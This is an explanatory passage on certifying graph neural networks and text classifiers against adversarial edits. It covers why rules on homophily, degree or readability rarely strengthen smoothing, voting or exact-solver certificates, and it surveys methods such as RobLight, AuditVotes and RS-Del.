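As far as published work up to late 2026 shows, no certificate requires an edited graph to keep the original's degree distribution or homophily, or an injected paper to be readable. The exact verifiers GNNev and RobLight still rely on edit limits and lists of changeable links. In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025), RobLight handled limits of one to five edits on GNNs with up to four layers.

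Such rules would often make no difference to smoothing certificates. When the noise applies equally to every missing link, the proof depends only on how many links the attacker adds and deletes. Excluding edits that lower homophily leaves the guarantee unchanged unless it also lowers the maximum number of edits allowed. Certificates based on voting have a similar limitation, because they count how many parts of the data the edits can affect.

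An exact solver could benefit, but only from constraints it can handle. The homophily score of Chen and colleagues divides by lengths that change with every link, so it isn't linear in the edits. A rule about the whole graph also connects distant parts of it, and an attacker can offset a harmful link near the target with a harmless edit elsewhere. Requiring every node's degree to stay the same would be easier to handle, since it adds one linear equation per node, and it would also fix the weights that a GCN gives to links. But it would still allow harmful link swaps.

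Rules about single edits are much easier to certify. If only 27 new links to a Cora paper were plausible, an attacker who could add up to three would have 3,303 possible graphs, and a computer could run the GNN on all of them. If the attacker could link it to any other paper in Cora, there would be more than three billion. The verifiers' lists of changeable links could be limited to the plausible ones, but the guarantee would then depend on the lists including every link a real attacker might use.

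Homophily does help certification in other ways. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* found stronger guarantees on artificial graphs that were denser or more homophilous. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the similarity of nodes' features to repair each noisy copy of the graph before the GNN classifies it, and discards votes with low confidence. On CiteSeer, this raised certified accuracy against up to 20 added links from 14.7% to 72.6%. The attacker can still add any links within the budget, but can't edit the features that guide the repairs.

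Readability is harder still, because no formula separates readable texts from unreadable ones. A proof could use a language model to test readability, but it would then have to cover every text that the model classifies as readable, including those it misclassifies. The certificates against injected nodes avoid this by allowing any features, so they cover every readable paper along with many sets of features that no real paper could have.

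### Certificates for text

Certificates for text classifiers mostly cover either replacements from a fixed synonym list or a limited edit distance. With a synonym list, the proof has to cover every combination of replacements. The guarantee depends on the quality of the list and doesn't extend to rewording by language models. For edit distance, *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* cites *RS-Del*, a 2023 method by Huang and colleagues that classifies copies of a sequence with random parts deleted. If RS-Del deletes each character with probability 0.9 and the top class wins 95% of the votes, that class's share after r replaced characters is at least 0.9^r − 0.05, which stays above one half for up to five replacements. But at that deletion rate each copy keeps only about a tenth of the text, and a single replacement can still reverse the text's meaning.
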